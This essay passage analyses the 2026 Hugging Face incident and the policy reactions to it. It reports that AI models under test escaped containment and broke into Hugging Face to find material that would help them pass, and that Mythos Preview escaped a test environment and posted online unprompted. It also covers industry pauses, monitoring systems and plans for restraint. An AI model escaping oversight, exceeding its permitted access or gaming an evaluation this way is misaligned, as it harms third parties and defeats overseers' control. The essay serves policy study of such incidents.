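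The Hugging Face incident began as a test of an unreleased OpenAI model's hacking skills. The model and GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face to look for material to help them pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity disrupted an internal service, so security staff closed the routes they knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The people leading the response did not yet understand how significant the agents' behaviour was, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. This fits Gwern's description of a warning that looks like a bug someone has already fixed, and it happened at a company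 with many AI safety specialists.

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the reaction was much stronger than after the two earlier incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Anthropic | Reviewed its own tests and found three similar incidents |
| 3 August | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | Asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing |
| 3 August | 15 Republican state attorneys general | Demanded that OpenAI preserve its records |
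| August | OpenAI | Said it had paused some training for two weeks |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei | Called for the industry to slow down |
| 29 September | White House and six AI companies | Signed a voluntary safety accord |

Anthropic's review is an example of a company learning from a peer's accident. It took days, whereas many banks left known weaknesses open for years after the Bangladesh theft. But Anthropic only had to search its own records, which is much easier than rebuilding a payment network. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies also added tools to detect and stop dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's new system alerts staff within 30 minutes and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the problem in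 that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the article, welcomed the pauses but thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

The incident's contribution to the wider demand for restraint is harder to judge. Nolan says the wave of incidents prompted an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatures by a later count and asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development across the industry. But the reason it gives is that companies may be close to automating AI research, and it doesn't mention Hugging Face. Its signatories may have held that view for some time and found July a good moment to express it.

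The accord of 29 September is the most official step taken since the incident, although nobody has shown that the incident caused it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If that is fair, the accord is closer to a safety programme for continued rapid development than to a restraint on it.

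### Does it matter who gives the warning?

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that the July incident was not very new. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it had already disclosed that the model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, an extortion campaign that AI appeared to run from start to finish. The essay suggests that July's incidents may have received more attention partly because the AI companies, which have authority on the subject, stressed that they mattered.

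| Incident | Who publicised it | A person chose the target? | Political reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign | Anthropic, in a dedicated report | Yes | Front pages, one hearing |
| Mexican government breach | Smaller security companies | Yes | Very little |
| Mythos Preview's escape | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | No | Very little |
| JadePuffer | Sysdig | Unclear | Very little |
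| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face, prominently | No | Letters, pauses, calls to slow down |

The comparison gives the theory some support. The two incidents that AI companies publicised prominently got the most attention. Mythos Preview's escape got little even though Anthropic disclosed it, so how an incident is presented seems to matter as well as who discloses it. But attention to the espionage campaign faded within weeks, even though an authoritative source had publicised it in a prominent report. An authoritative source may be enough to get an incident wide attention but not to produce action.

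Other explanations fit at least as well. The essay concedes that the July incident was a very good story, and a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared the 23-page report on it to a science-fiction novel. The incident was also more serious than Anthropic's similar cases, because the models found and used a new flaw. No spy or thief had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so the developer was the obvious party to question. Five incidents are too few to show which of at least four possible causes mattered most.

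This last explanation is a reason to doubt that an attack on a bank would lead to restraint, because most such attacks can be blamed on a criminal or a hostile state. After the Binance theft, the FBI directed attention to North Korea's hackers rather than to the role of AI.

AI companies would also often be unable to give the warning, because they can't see how attackers use open-weight models. In South Korea, a security company revealed the AI's role instead.

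Even when AI companies do know, not everyone trusts what they say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf therefore doesn't want Amodei to decide how fast the industry should go. A central bank would know less about the models, but it would have less to gain from exaggerating what they can do, and banks already listen to it. Banks may have reacted quickly to Mythos Preview partly because Anthropic announced the danger and supervisors repeated it.

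### More AI as the answer to AI

The natural response to an AI-enabled attack is to use more AI in defence. Hugging Face did so during the incident, running a Chinese AI model on its own computers to help counter the intrusion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" on the day OpenAI admitted its role. In that admission, OpenAI argued that models with such hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do.

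Banks have good reason to use AI for defense, since AI agents could finish an attack overnight. But doing so makes banks and their supervisors depend on AI companies for protection. This gives them a reason to want each new model quickly, and their payments help fund the next one. An AI-enabled attack could therefore increase demand for more capable AI among the people it frightened most.

Joshua Saxe thinks the right response is to use more AI in defence. Saxe founded the team at Meta that tests what advanced models can do in cybersecurity, and has since co-founded a security company. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe said defenders had fixed tens of thousands of flaws with AI's help, while attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known flaws. Saxe also said the US government had temporarily held back Mythos and GPT-5.6 because of their hacking abilities, and that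 releasing them sooner would have done more good than harm.

The South Korean attacks support part of this argument. Holding back the best models did not protect the banks, but better tools for finding forgotten websites might have. Criminals would also keep the open-weight models they already have if US companies slowed down. On this view, an AI-enabled theft that led every bank to adopt AI defences would be a complete success, and it would be perverse to wish it had frightened people more.

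But defenders may have done well partly because attackers could not use the strongest models. If so, their success is weak evidence for releasing those models sooner. Better defence protects banks from thieves who use AI, but it does much less about the danger of an AI company losing control of a model during training. Saxe accepts some of this, and expects regulation to be needed because companies have no commercial reason to make their models as safe as society would want. Saxe says that in an ideal world the industry might pause to catch up on safety, but Chinese and American laboratories are unlikely to agree to it.

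Defence and restraint can also help each other, since banks can use any extra time to repair their systems. Qualys' figures for 2025 suggest that its customers fixed about 70% of known exploited flaws within six weeks. At the slower pace Bitsight measured in finance, banks would fix only about 22% in that time. A six-week delay in attackers' access to a better model would help a sector that patches quickly much more than one that patches slowly.

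### Acting without an attack

In November 2026 Anthropic decided to delay pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presents the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as one of several voluntary steps towards the rules Anthropic wants for the whole industry. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

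This is some evidence that companies can show restraint before a disaster. The six-week pause was also a competitive sacrifice, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But only two months earlier, Amodei had cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down. Although the pause had no immediate trigger, the July warning probably contributed to it.

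The delay may also achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. At the pace Bitsight measured, banks would fix about 2% of their known exploited flaws in three days.

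Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Lifland favours a much longer slowdown, starting with a pause and an attempt to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. A single bank attack would therefore not settle how much to slow AI down, even among people who want it to slow.

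### What to prepare beforehand

In a crisis, governments tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They infer that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government were prepared. The example is also a reason for caution, because the policy that is ready may do little to address the cause of the crisis.

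Banks and AI companies would need different plans, with different triggers. A financial supervisor could commit to publishing the method within three days of a confirmed attack and requiring every exposed bank to close the weakness or isolate the affected system within two weeks. It would then publish the share of banks that had done so. The supervisor could do all this without waiting for investigators to determine whether AI was involved.

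A plan for restraint would depend on the AI's role in the attack. A government could decide in advance that if a model attacked targets nobody had given it, its developer would have to stop related training until outside investigators found the cause. If a criminal used an open-weight model to rob a bank, pausing one company's training would make little sense, so the plan might instead require stricter tests before anyone releases such a model. Amodei's proposed legislation would require audits and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Those evaluators could check whether a company had stopped training.

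Investigators also need to secure evidence quickly, before it disappears. AI companies could agree in advance to preserve records of suspicious sessions, which the attorneys general demanded of OpenAI only after the incident. Banks could keep their logs where an intruder can't change them. If the attacker used an open-weight model, the best evidence may be on the attacker's own servers, so police and security companies would need arrangements for seizing it and sharing it across borders. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help with this.

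Saxe proposes an observatory that would track how attackers and defenders use AI, much as health authorities mapped COVID-19 infections. As far as Saxe knows, no friendly government has one. It could help settle whether AI had caused a rise in thefts and warn officials when a frightening story was not typical. People who want restraint have particular reason to want this accuracy, because if they call every bank fraud an AI disaster, the public may stop listening before a serious one happens. According to Saxe, donors are willing to pay for the observatory, but it still needs a leader who understands AI, security and statistics and can explain the results to politicians.
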